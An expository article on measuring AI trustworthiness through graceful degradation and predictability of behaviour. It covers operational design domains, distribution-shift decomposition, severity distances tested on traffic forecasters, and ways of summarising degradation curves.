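# Measuring the trustworthiness of an AI system: graceful degradation and transparency of behaviour

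## Trustworthiness as two measurable properties

The trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the set of properties that would justify a person or an authority in depending on it, for example to drive a car, read a medical scan or manage a company's software. Much of what people mean by the word is hard to measure, but two parts of it can be measured. One is graceful degradation, a gradual and bounded loss of performance as conditions move away from those the system's makers planned for. The other is transparency of behaviour, the degree to which people can know in advance what the system will do and where it will fail.

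A good score on a standard test does not show that a system degrades gracefully or that its behaviour is transparent. Two image classifiers can each score 95% on the same photographs but behave quite differently in fog, and they can differ in whether anyone could have predicted their mistakes.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

People often say "trust" when they mean one of several other things. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, pulls these apart in a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness belongs to the system, and in Tate's definition it has three conditions:

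1. When people use the system correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids undesirable actions.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

A self-driving car fails the condition about users if it leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs sudden, decisive action, however good the driving software is, because people are very bad at monitoring a task in which they take no part. Tate also cites software for reading medical images such as mammograms. It helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics it raised costs without raising detection rates, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is a laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

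Even a system that meets all three conditions may be useless to a regulator who cannot tell that it does. Tate compares this with early civil engineering, when people could often put up a bridge more easily than they could work out what load it would bear. A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence they need depends on the risks and benefits, and the confidence they can justify depends on the evidence. Engineers usually set out this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use.

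Tate therefore argues that designers cannot "build in" trust, although much industry writing urges them to. A tailor can make a garment durable without involving anyone else, but appropriate trust depends on other people, who want different things. Regulators look for conformity with laws and standards, while buyers also want value for money. Operators need a sound sense of which tasks to hand over. Designers have to work with each group, by trial and error, to find out what leads its members to rely on the system to the right degree. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it told the public that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no useful information.

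Tate's argument is about trust, and it does not rule out designing for trustworthiness or measuring it. But Tate rejects the metaphor of transparency as a clear window through which every observer sees the same thing, because an explanation that helps an operator may be worthless to a regulator. Any figure for transparency of behaviour therefore has to be reported with who is predicting the behaviour and what information they have. The measurable part of transparency is predictability, which is how accurately those people, or a statistical model acting for them, forecast the system's successes, failures and actions.

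### Training data, distribution shift and confidence

Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data. The training distribution is the range of situations those examples come from and how often each occurs. A pedestrian detector might learn from a million street photographs, most of them taken in daytime and dry weather. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use. Snow and a new camera are both distribution shifts for this detector.

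A classifier, meaning a system that sorts inputs into categories, normally attaches a confidence to each answer. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, a survey centred on computer vision, gives the usual recipe. A neural network computes a raw score $y_i$ for each of $N$ categories, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j}}$$

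If the detector's raw score is 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian", its confidence in a pedestrian is $e^4/(e^4+e^1)$, or about 95%. Scores of −6 and −9 would give the same confidence, because only the gap between the scores matters. The formula compares the categories and has no term for whether the image resembles anything in the training data. A network can therefore assign high confidence to a wrong answer about a kind of image absent from its training data.

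Dymond sees the danger in this combination. Any system will make errors on unfamiliar data, and the harm comes from those made with high confidence, because nobody downstream has a reason to check them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, computed a high probability of winning the one match it lost to the world champion, until a pivotal move changed the game. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with its actual success rate, and distribution shift tends to destroy that agreement.

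A single confidence score mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a photograph of a figure half hidden behind a bus, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data and matters more for graceful degradation.

### Where graceful degradation comes from

According to Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, the term "fault-tolerant computing" dates from the mid-1960s, when engineers had already been worrying about unreliable hardware for more than a decade. By the early 1970s, "graceful degradation of performance" was part of the field's vocabulary. Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues (1973) use the phrase in *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing*, a report for the US Navy and the defence research agency ARPA. They describe outcomes of a broken part that range from no externally visible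 incorrect result to the collapse of the whole system. Between these extremes, some portion of the system stays available, possibly with less capacity.

One of their cases would now be called distribution shift. A telephone system in Kuala Lumpur collapsed twice in two years, with significant damage to its hardware. Both collapses happened a few minutes before the annual horse race, in an exchange that served a community known for gambling. The operating staff, who might have noticed the overload, were at the track. The designers had assumed that calls were essentially independent and random, which was reasonable except on race day.

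Parhami treats degradation as one stage in a chain that runs from defect through fault, error and malfunction to degradation and failure, and illustrates the chain with car brakes. A weak joint in the fluid pipe is a defect, and when it breaks the system is faulty. Fluid leaks away, which puts the system in an erroneous state, but the driver notices nothing until they press the pedal. The pressure is then too low, which is a malfunction, and the car slows less than it should, which is degradation. In a car without a warning light, this weaker braking is the first sign the driver gets. Failure comes when the car does not stop in time. Slow decline is useful here because it warns people as well as preserving some performance.

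Later work tried to make the idea precise. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) proposed writing an ordered family of specifications for a program instead of a single one. Each specification is tied to a set of constraints, and stronger constraints correspond to more restrictive specifications. A designer can then state in advance what weaker behaviour is still acceptable when some constraints no longer hold.

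In this older sense, graceful degradation concerns a machine that has lost some of its parts. Dymond applies the term to machine learning, where the machine is intact but its inputs have changed. The aim is to limit the drop in a model's performance as its data moves further from the training distribution. Dymond's example is a drone that surveys a coastline after a tsunami. If the drone encounters a scene unlike its training images, it could flag its uncertainty and recommend that a person catalogue the area. It could also give a coarser answer, reporting that land is flooded without naming the type of land underneath. Or an operator could label the new images so that the model can learn from them. The coarser answer is closest to what the engineers of 1973 meant, since the system provides less but what it provides is still correct.

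### Four imagined detectors

A system can have one of graceful degradation and transparency of behaviour without the other, although slow failure usually gives warning, as the brakes do. Four imagined pedestrian detectors for a delivery vehicle illustrate this. Each misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air, and all the figures are invented.

| Detector | Missed in clear air, light fog and dense fog | What people can foresee | What the operator can do |
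|---|---|---|---|
| A: gradual, predictable | 2%, 6%, 20% | Engineers' forecasts of the miss rate hold up, and confidence drops on the images where errors occur | Slow down as the fog thickens |
| B: gradual, unpredictable | 2%, 6%, 20% on average | Rates vary widely from one fog to the next, and confidence stays high on the errors | Keep a wide margin in any fog |
| C: sudden, predictable | 2%, 2%, 90% | Collapse always comes when visibility falls to 80 metres, which a separate sensor can measure | Stop the vehicle before that point |
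| D: sudden, unpredictable | 2%, 2%, 90% | Collapse comes at a different visibility on different streets, with no change in confidence | Keep the vehicle out of fog altogether |

Detectors A and B have the same average curve, so a test that only plots misses against fog cannot distinguish them. The same goes for C and D. An evaluator who asks only whether failures are predictable would group A and C together, although one of them still finds four in five pedestrians in dense fog and the other finds one in ten.

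The table does not give a single ranking, either. C fails abruptly, but many operators would prefer it to B because they can write its limit into the operational design domain, the specification of conditions in which the vehicle may drive. C may even be safer than A where the vehicle can pull over, since a parked vehicle cannot hit anyone, while A would still be driving with a 20% miss rate. On a fast road, where stopping in fog is dangerous, A is the better choice. The value of each property depends on the fallback, which is what the system does when it can no longer perform its task.

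Predictability also depends on whether the question is about many cases or a single one. An engineer may be able to forecast how many pedestrians in a thousand a detector will miss without knowing which ones.

### Two pillars from 128 works

The research literature contains a broader version of the same division. In their 2026 paper *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues looked for a shared account of what makes an autonomous system trustworthy. They ran a rapid literature review, which gives up some of the rigour of a full systematic review to save time. A manual search with citation tracking produced 112 works. They then screened 343 further database records with the help of a language model and added 16 of them, for a total of 128.

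Máté and colleagues found no unified view of trustworthiness. Some taxonomies list five characteristics and others more than forty. The disagreements came from how each work defines an autonomous system, which aspects of autonomy it stresses, whose perspective it takes, and how critical the application is. Despite these differences, they saw a common core of two properties. Ability is the technical capability to perform correctly and reliably. Assessability is how far people can evaluate or verify that behaviour and so have justified confidence in it.

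To make the pillars measurable, Máté and colleagues drew on a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; transparency and accountability; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The researchers set aside privacy and fairness and split the paired entries, which leaves nine.

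| Pillar | Characteristic | Meaning | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Validity | Performs as intended and meets its requirements | Test coverage, detection rate for out-of-distribution inputs |
| Ability | Reliability | Keeps delivering correct service | Mean time to failure, failure rate |
| Ability | Safety | No catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings | Safety integrity levels from industrial and automotive standards |
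| Ability | Security | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Vulnerability counts, attack success rate |
| Ability | Resilience | Stays dependable under change | Recovery time, degradation levels |
| Assessability | Transparency | People can get information about the system and its outputs | Levels in the IEEE P7001 transparency standard |
| Assessability | Explainability | Methods exist that clarify its behaviour | Fidelity and comprehensibility scores |
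| Assessability | Interpretability | People can derive meaning from its behaviour | User understanding scores, prediction accuracy |
| Assessability | Accountability | A mechanism links events to a responsible person or body | Completeness of audit trails |

Graceful degradation and predictability occupy a small part of this table. Degradation levels appear under resilience, which NIST defines to include the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Prediction accuracy appears under interpretability. NIST uses transparency to mean the availability of information about a system, which is different from predictability. A developer could publish every log and design document and still leave users unable to predict what the system will do, while an opaque system can be quite predictable if it has a long record of regular behaviour.

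Tate's two conditions on performance assume correct use, whereas NIST wants a robust system to minimise potential harm to people even in an unexpected setting. NIST also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, although those qualities are hard to establish in an opaque one. The seven characteristics appear in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance from January 2023 that is now under revision. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled *SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0*.

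Máté and colleagues map twenty works onto the model's two pillars, and seventeen of them address both. They present the mapping as an interpretive coding that readers can inspect, not as proof that the field has converged. Categories this broad would cover most accounts of trustworthiness anyway. Tate's paper and the NIST framework are among the twenty, so their agreement with the model does not independently confirm it. The model still needs empirical validation, as Máté and colleagues say, and they note that measures of assessability are less standardised than measures of ability.

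Their one worked example is a robot vacuum cleaner. They start with the people concerned and find that users and certification agencies want different things. Users care whether the machine cleans well, returns to its dock and frees itself when stuck, and whether a model with a camera leaks pictures of their home. Certifiers want documented failure times, electrical safety, a security analysis, compliance with data protection law and detailed logs. The list of properties for users therefore leaves out safety, security and accountability and adds privacy. Validity is measured by floor coverage, room recognition and the rate of successful returns to the dock, and reliability by the time between failures and the rate of getting stuck. Scores are then grouped into levels, with illustrative thresholds for floor coverage of 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%.

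The example exposes a weakness in the procedure. Safety is dropped from the users' list because users largely do not think about it in a vacuum cleaner, which is a fact about their trust, not about the machine. Máté and colleagues also suggest checking that trustworthiness scores correlate with the trust people report. This check is useful if those people judge well, but if they are overconfident, it would favour measures with the same bias. Testing scores against what the system later does avoids this problem.

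### Fairness, privacy and good intent

Many writers would say that two properties leave out too much. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) collects lists of trustworthiness qualities from research papers and standards, and ethical qualities appear throughout. One list has five principles: doing good, doing no harm, preserving human decision-making, justice, and being easy to understand. Few people would call a system trustworthy if it treated one group of people worse than another or sent their data to strangers, even if it degraded gracefully and predictably.

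Máté and colleagues reply that fairness and privacy belong to a different level. Ability and assessability relate what a system does to what its makers intend it to do, but they don't measure whether that intention is good. Fairness and privacy constrain the intention. Once the people responsible adopt such a constraint, meeting it becomes a matter of ability, and showing that the system meets it becomes a matter of assessability. For the pedestrian detector, a fairness requirement might be that the miss rate for children must not exceed the rate for adults by more than a set amount. An evaluator can then track that gap as the fog thickens, as with overall misses, and check whether it was predictable.

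They treat benevolence and integrity similarly. These ideas come from studies of trust between people, and the authors think a machine cannot intend good or be honest as a person can. That leaves the designers' intent, which outsiders can judge if they can inspect the design.

The reply works where someone can write the requirement down. That is still difficult for fairness and doing good. Chance and colleagues describe methods for checking functional correctness as relatively mature, but say that robust methods and metrics for fairness and doing good remain a challenge. The main point of the objection also still holds, because a system built for a bad purpose could score well on both properties. Someone has to decide separately whether the purpose is acceptable before the scores can count in favour of using the system.

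## Planned conditions and distance from them

A claim that a system degrades gracefully describes how its performance changes with distance from planned conditions. Measuring that distance requires choosing a reference point. For the four imagined pedestrian detectors, the reference was clear air, and performance fell as fog thickened. A detector trained in a foggy harbour town might do worse in clear air, so measured from the same reference, it would seem to improve as conditions worsened.

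The axis also needs a severity scale, which measures how far conditions have moved from the reference. Evaluators have to compute severity without using the system's errors. If they graded fog conditions by how many pedestrians a detector missed, every detector's performance would fall as severity rose, by definition.

### Three boundaries that rarely coincide

"Outside" can mean outside the training data, outside the written specification, or outside the conditions in which the system works. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, give each boundary a definition:

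- The in-distribution domain contains inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.
- The operational design domain contains the conditions in which engineers designed the system to function.
- The model scope contains every input on which one particular model gives a correct answer.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not learn the sign if only a few training images contain it. The model may also fail on a sign that its training data do cover, because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

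Training data can also extend beyond the design domain. Dario and colleagues studied software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their design domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach path, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within set angles. They used a public training set of 12,212 synthetic images, but only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside the domain, so they discarded the rest before training.

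The 64% refers only to the approach cone, because the dataset records the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather. When the researchers later added artificial fog to test images, the recorded positions stayed the same. A monitor that checks only the cone would accept those images, although the written domain excludes fog.

Users care most about the model scope, the set of inputs the model handles correctly, but evaluators cannot measure distance from it. They would need the correct answer for every possible input to determine the scope, and the measurement would be circular because a model, by definition, never fails inside its scope. Evaluators therefore measure from the training data or the written domain and find out how far correct behaviour extends beyond it.

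### How engineers write a design domain

ISO 34503, the current international standard for road vehicles (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023), sorts conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and lighting; and dynamic elements, meaning traffic and the vehicle itself. A draft of the standard (ISO, 2022) defines some of these numerically. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, its developer must state that limit, because an unqualified entry for rain would include every intensity. Conditions can also depend on each other. For example, a vehicle might have a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

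Software can check a domain written in a machine-readable format. ASAM (2025), a standards association for the car industry, released such a format, OpenODD 1.0.0, in April 2025. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, use a closely related notation for a parking assistant. Their tool translates the domain into logical formulas and tests a current situation against them:

| Role in the domain | Condition | Current situation | Does the condition hold? |
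|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Length over 12 metres | 13 metres | Yes |
| Required | On a curve | On a curve | Yes |
| Excluded | Surface is a puddle or snow-covered, and location is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane | Snow-covered, on the shoulder | Yes |

The situation meets both requirements but also matches the exclusion, so it is outside the domain. The exclusion applies only when a bad surface and a bad location occur together. A snow-covered space elsewhere would be inside the domain, whether or not the engineers intended that. The example has no term for lighting, so the tool would accept an otherwise suitable space in complete darkness.

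Omissions like this are unavoidable. ISO calls the real conditions where a vehicle will drive its target operational domain, and expects no practical design domain to cover all of them. Vehicles therefore need a fallback for when they leave the design domain. In an earlier concept paper for its format, ASAM says a description can be complete only in the sense that it assigns every attribute on a given list, because no list of attributes is exhaustive.

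Aviation and rail engineers have adopted the idea too. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a rail inspection system whose domain limits image brightness, rotation (at most 30 degrees either way) and displacement of the part (at most 5 millimetres). But Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the conditions, so they let the system learn from examples instead.

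*Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) describes two ways to set the boundary of the written domain. Engineers can work from the inside by joining up the conditions they have covered, or from the outside by grouping the cases in which the system misbehaves and adding a safety margin. Either method can produce a boundary that is too cautious or too ambitious. Working from failures also brings the written domain closer to the model scope, which is sensible for safety but makes any later claim that the system performs well inside its domain look stronger than it should.

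A condition is either inside or outside a written domain. For the rail system, images rotated by 31 and by 90 degrees are both outside, though the 90-degree images are much further out. With a single attribute such as rotation, an evaluator can count the degrees past the limit. Combining rain, darkness and heavy traffic into one number is harder, because someone has to decide how much rain is equivalent to how much darkness. Many researchers avoid this decision by computing a statistical distance between two sets of data.

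### Changes in inputs and changes in correct answers

Whether such a distance can work depends on what has changed. Here $x$ is an input and $y$ is the correct output. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the relation between inputs and correct outputs, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. If the pedestrian detector's owner starts to use it at night, the images change, but a person in the road is still a pedestrian. In a concept shift, $p(x)$ stays the same and $p(y \mid x)$ changes. If a new rule requires the detector to count people on electric scooters as pedestrians, the streets look the same as before, but some of the old answers are now wrong. Hodge and colleagues also define label shift, in which the mix of categories $p(y)$ changes while the inputs within each category look the same.

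A distance computed from inputs alone is zero for a pure concept shift, no matter how many errors the shift causes. Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), for working out how much of a drop in performance comes from each. In its motivating example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland.

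The two states can only be compared on people whose characteristics occur in both. Let $P$ be the population in the training state and $Q$ the population in the new state, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average error in each state for people with characteristics $x$. Cai and colleagues construct a shared population $S$ that gives most weight to characteristics common in both states:

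$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The rise in error then splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

This example uses invented figures that match the two real accuracies. Suppose there are only three groups of people, and only group B lives in both states.

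| Group | Share of West Virginia | Share of Maryland | Error in West Virginia | Error in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 28% | none to measure |
| B | 50% | 50% | 32% | 37% |
| C | 0% | 50% | none to measure | 41% |

Average error rises from 30% to 39%, a loss of nine points. The shared population is group B.

1. Group B was harder than average in West Virginia already, at 32% against 30%. This accounts for two points. Developers can respond by giving people like those in group B more weight in training.
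2. The same kind of person is harder to predict in Maryland, at 37% against 32%. This accounts for five points and is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. Developers may need new labelled data from Maryland, or extra information about each person.
3. Maryland has people of a kind absent from the training data, which raises its average from 37% to 39%. This accounts for two points, and the remedy is to collect data on group C.

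In real data, the groups are less clearly separated. Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which state a record comes from, and they count records it cannot place confidently as shared. They warn that the division between the two terms for changed inputs can be somewhat arbitrary. DISDE also needs correct answers from the new state, so it can explain a loss of performance but cannot provide a severity score independent of errors.

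### Two common distances

The Wasserstein-1 distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic both compare two sets of numbers without using the system's errors. Suppose a road sensor counts 40, 60, 80 and 100 vehicles in four periods on a weekday, and 20, 30, 40 and 50 in the same periods at the weekend.

For Wasserstein-1, sort both lists, pair them off from smallest to largest, and average the gaps. The gaps here are 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the distance is 35 vehicles. In general, with $F^{-1}(u)$ and $G^{-1}(u)$ as the values below which a fraction $u$ of each set lies,

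$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\right|du$$

The KS statistic is the largest difference between the fractions of each set that lie at or below the same value:

$$D = \max_x \left|F(x)-G(x)\right|$$

All four weekend counts are at or below 50, but only one of the four weekday counts is, so $D$ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. $D$ can never exceed 1, so if the weekend counts fell to nearly zero, it would reach 1 and stay there, while Wasserstein-1 would keep growing with the gap. Wasserstein-1 has the units of the data, so a distance in vehicles cannot be compared with one in miles per hour.

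Both measures ignore the order of the readings. If traffic rises through four counts one morning and falls through the same four counts on another, both measures give a distance of zero between the two mornings.

### Severity scores that did not predict errors

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether such distances identify the shifts that harm a model. They used two forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which their developers had trained on large collections of time series, and did not train them further.

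The data came from three road-sensor datasets. METR-LA (207 sensors) and PEMS-BAY (325) record speed every five minutes, and LargeST-SD (716) records the number of vehicles every 15 minutes. Each model forecast a sensor's next 12 readings from its last 512. The researchers built three shifts in each dataset: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a group in a different location. They measured a shift's severity as the Wasserstein-1 distance between the raw readings in the reference and shifted conditions, averaged over sensors. They measured a model's degradation as the percentage change in its mean absolute error, which is the average gap between forecast and reading.

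| Dataset | Shift | Severity | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 mph | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 mph | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other location | 5.5 mph | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 mph | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 mph | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other location | 3.5 mph | −19.9% | −20.1% |
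| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 vehicles | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 vehicles | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other location | 92.6 vehicles | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Error fell in seven of the nine shifts. In every dataset, the most severe shift was to off-peak hours, where both models improved. The largest rise in error, 29% for Chronos-2, came in the LargeST-SD weekend shift, which had the lowest severity score in its dataset. An engineer who investigated that dataset's shifts in order of severity would have examined the weekend shift last.

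The researchers also computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if the more severe shifts always do more harm and −1 if they always do less. It was −0.47 over the nine shifts, with the two models averaged. A value that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.20), so the study does not establish that severe shifts are safer, but it also found no sign that they are more harmful. The KS statistic and the plain difference in means did no better.

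Off-peak traffic may be easier to forecast, which would hide any harm from the shift. Bishi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using each model's advantage over a simple historical average. The correlation was no longer negative, but it was close to zero (+0.02), and LargeST-SD weekends still showed the largest loss of advantage. The METR-LA location shift no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average worsened even more. The results also depend on the error measure. In LargeST-SD off-peak hours, Chronos-2's error fell by a third when measured in vehicles, but rose by 63% relative to the small flows at those hours.

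### Why the distance and the error came apart

Both models standardise their inputs. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean $m$ of the recent readings, divides by their standard deviation $s$, makes its forecast on this common scale, and converts the result back:

$$f(x) = s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)+m$$

Here $g$ is the rest of the network. Multiplying every reading by a positive number $a$ and adding $b$ changes the mean to $am+b$ and the standard deviation to $as$, so the standardised readings stay the same. The network therefore computes the same internal forecast, and the final forecast is $f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b$.

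In the sensor example, the weekday counts have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 22.4, and the weekend counts have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of about 11.2. Both lists become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 after standardising, so the network receives the same input even though the Wasserstein-1 distance between the raw counts is 35 vehicles. If the later readings have also halved, the error halves and the relative error stays the same. Adding a constant $b$ to every reading, past and future, leaves the error unchanged but increases the distance to $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large.

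Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. Doubling a real series exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed the model's error by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

The proof explains why a severe shift can be harmless, but not why a mild one did damage. If level and scale were the whole problem, distances computed on standardised readings should have worked, but they did not, with correlations of −0.56 for Wasserstein-1 and −0.44 for KS. The retraining experiments suggest another cause. Graph WaveNet, a forecaster trained on a particular road network, had an average error of 29.3 vehicles on LargeST-SD weekends after training on weekdays only, and 15.4 after training on the same amount of data with some weekends included. The shape of a weekend day's traffic seems to matter, and neither distance measures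 it because both ignore the order of the readings. Chronos-2's error also rose far more on Saturdays (67%) than on Sundays (2%).

The day of the week was more useful than the distances. On weekends the historical average had an error of 21.6 vehicles, lower than TimesFM (23.8) and Chronos-2 (26.1). Using separate validation data, the researchers built a rule that picks Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends. An engineer can write the day of the week into a design domain, but could only learn that it matters by measuring weekend and weekday errors separately.

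Bishi and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which compared whole datasets and found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of forecasting models. Bishi and colleagues respond that differences in level and scale probably contribute strongly to distances between datasets, whereas they study shifts within one deployment. This reply is incomplete, because a model that removes level and scale should also ignore those differences between datasets. The correlation may arise because a loss measured in the data's own units grows with the size of the numbers, as the distance does.

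The traffic result covers only one subject and two models, both of which standardise their inputs. When the researchers resampled the days, the interval for Chronos-2's weekend rise ran from 13% to 45%, but TimesFM's ran from −2% to 20%, which includes no rise. The LargeST-SD location result changed sign when they grouped the sensors differently. The researchers do not claim that every severity measure fails, and they leave open whether one tied to the forecasting task would succeed. The study shows that evaluators have to test a severity score against errors before they rely on it.

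### Undisclosed and very broad training data

For many current models, an evaluator cannot determine what the training data includes. The developers of Chronos-2 and TimesFM have not published their full training collections, so Bishi and colleagues could not check whether the models had already trained on the test data. Such overlap is plausible because PEMS-BAY and LargeST both appear unaltered in the public training collection of another forecasting model, Moirai. A model's low error on a dataset may therefore come from memorisation, even when the dataset is new to the evaluator.

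The traffic study reduces this problem by taking both the reference and the shifted condition from the same dataset. Any memorised data could then help on weekdays as well as weekends, although not necessarily by the same amount. However, "outside" now means outside a reference that the evaluators chose, not outside the training data. The 29% is a rise from weekdays to weekends, and both models may have trained on many weekends.

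Even full disclosure would not make it easy to tell what is unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the internet, because almost every topic occurs somewhere in its data. Evaluators therefore need to consider how often a topic occurs and in what combinations. A model may have trained on plenty of Welsh and plenty of tenancy law but on very few tenancy disputes in Welsh. Evaluators can test a model on texts written after its training ended, which it cannot have memorised, but these may still be similar to its training data, as a new football report resembles thousands of older ones.

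Stettinger and colleagues propose extending written design domains from vehicles to AI systems in general, though they acknowledge that this is challenging because each application has its own conditions. For a bank's customer-service assistant, the domain might list languages, products and the longest conversation the bank has tested. A general-purpose assistant may have no such list. ISO treats the highest level of driving automation, a car that can drive anywhere, as having an unlimited design domain. An assistant offered for any task also has an unlimited domain, so all its failures occur within its planned conditions. An evaluator can still choose a condition in which the assistant does well, such as short questions in English, and measure how much accuracy falls as the questions get longer or move into other languages. The evaluator has to report that starting condition with the result,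 because a different one could give a different curve.

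## Measures of how performance degrades

A degradation curve plots a system's performance against the severity of the test conditions. To draw one, an evaluator chooses a reference condition, tests the system there and at several greater severities, and connects the scores. A poor severity scale makes the curve unreliable, and Bishi and colleagues found that even a plausible scale can fail to predict harm.

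### Two curves with the same average

Suppose two invented systems get these percentages of cases right at six severities:

| Severity | 0 (reference) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 92 | 88 | 83 | 77 | 70 |
| System B | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 33 |

Both average 84.2%. A loses a little more at each step, while B hardly changes until it loses 60 points at once. Other summaries of the same scores separate them:

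| Summary | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of the six scores | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| Retained fraction | Score at severity 5 divided by score at severity 0 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Steepest drop | Largest fall between neighbouring severities | 7 points | 60 points |
| Worst case | Lowest score | 70 | 33 |

The last three all favour A, but B does better at every severity from 1 to 4. An operator who can reliably avoid severity 5 should prefer B.

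Small choices in the calculation can change the result. Many evaluators use the area under the curve instead of a plain average. The usual method, the trapezoid rule, averages each pair of neighbouring scores, so the two end points count half as much as the others. A then scores 84.5 and B scores 88.2, so B now looks better because its collapse falls on an end point.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) uses such an area, divided by performance on unaltered images, to test five object detectors on altered photographs. The average was 0.57 for rotated objects, 0.81 for shrunken ones, 0.94 for moved ones and 1.05 for enlarged ones, on which the detectors did better than on the originals. The area does not distinguish between kinds of error. With single objects on new backgrounds, the detector Faster R-CNN had the second-best area of the five (0.89), but its missed objects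 rose by 227%, the largest increase.

The steepest drop an evaluator measures depends on which severities they test. Someone who tried only severities 0, 2 and 4 would record 95, 95 and 93 for B and conclude that it barely degrades. Smaller steps between severities help distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one. A's drops would shrink, because each step would cover less of the decline, but if B's drop is truly sudden, it would stay close to 60 points.

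Extrapolating beyond the tested severities is also risky. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) tested detectors of radio-signal problems such as spoofing, and measured how well their scores separated two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At four evenly spaced shifts of increasing size, the average drop was 0.002, 0.010, 0.019 and 0.064. Extending a straight line through the second and third values would give about 0.028 for the fourth, less than half the actual drop.

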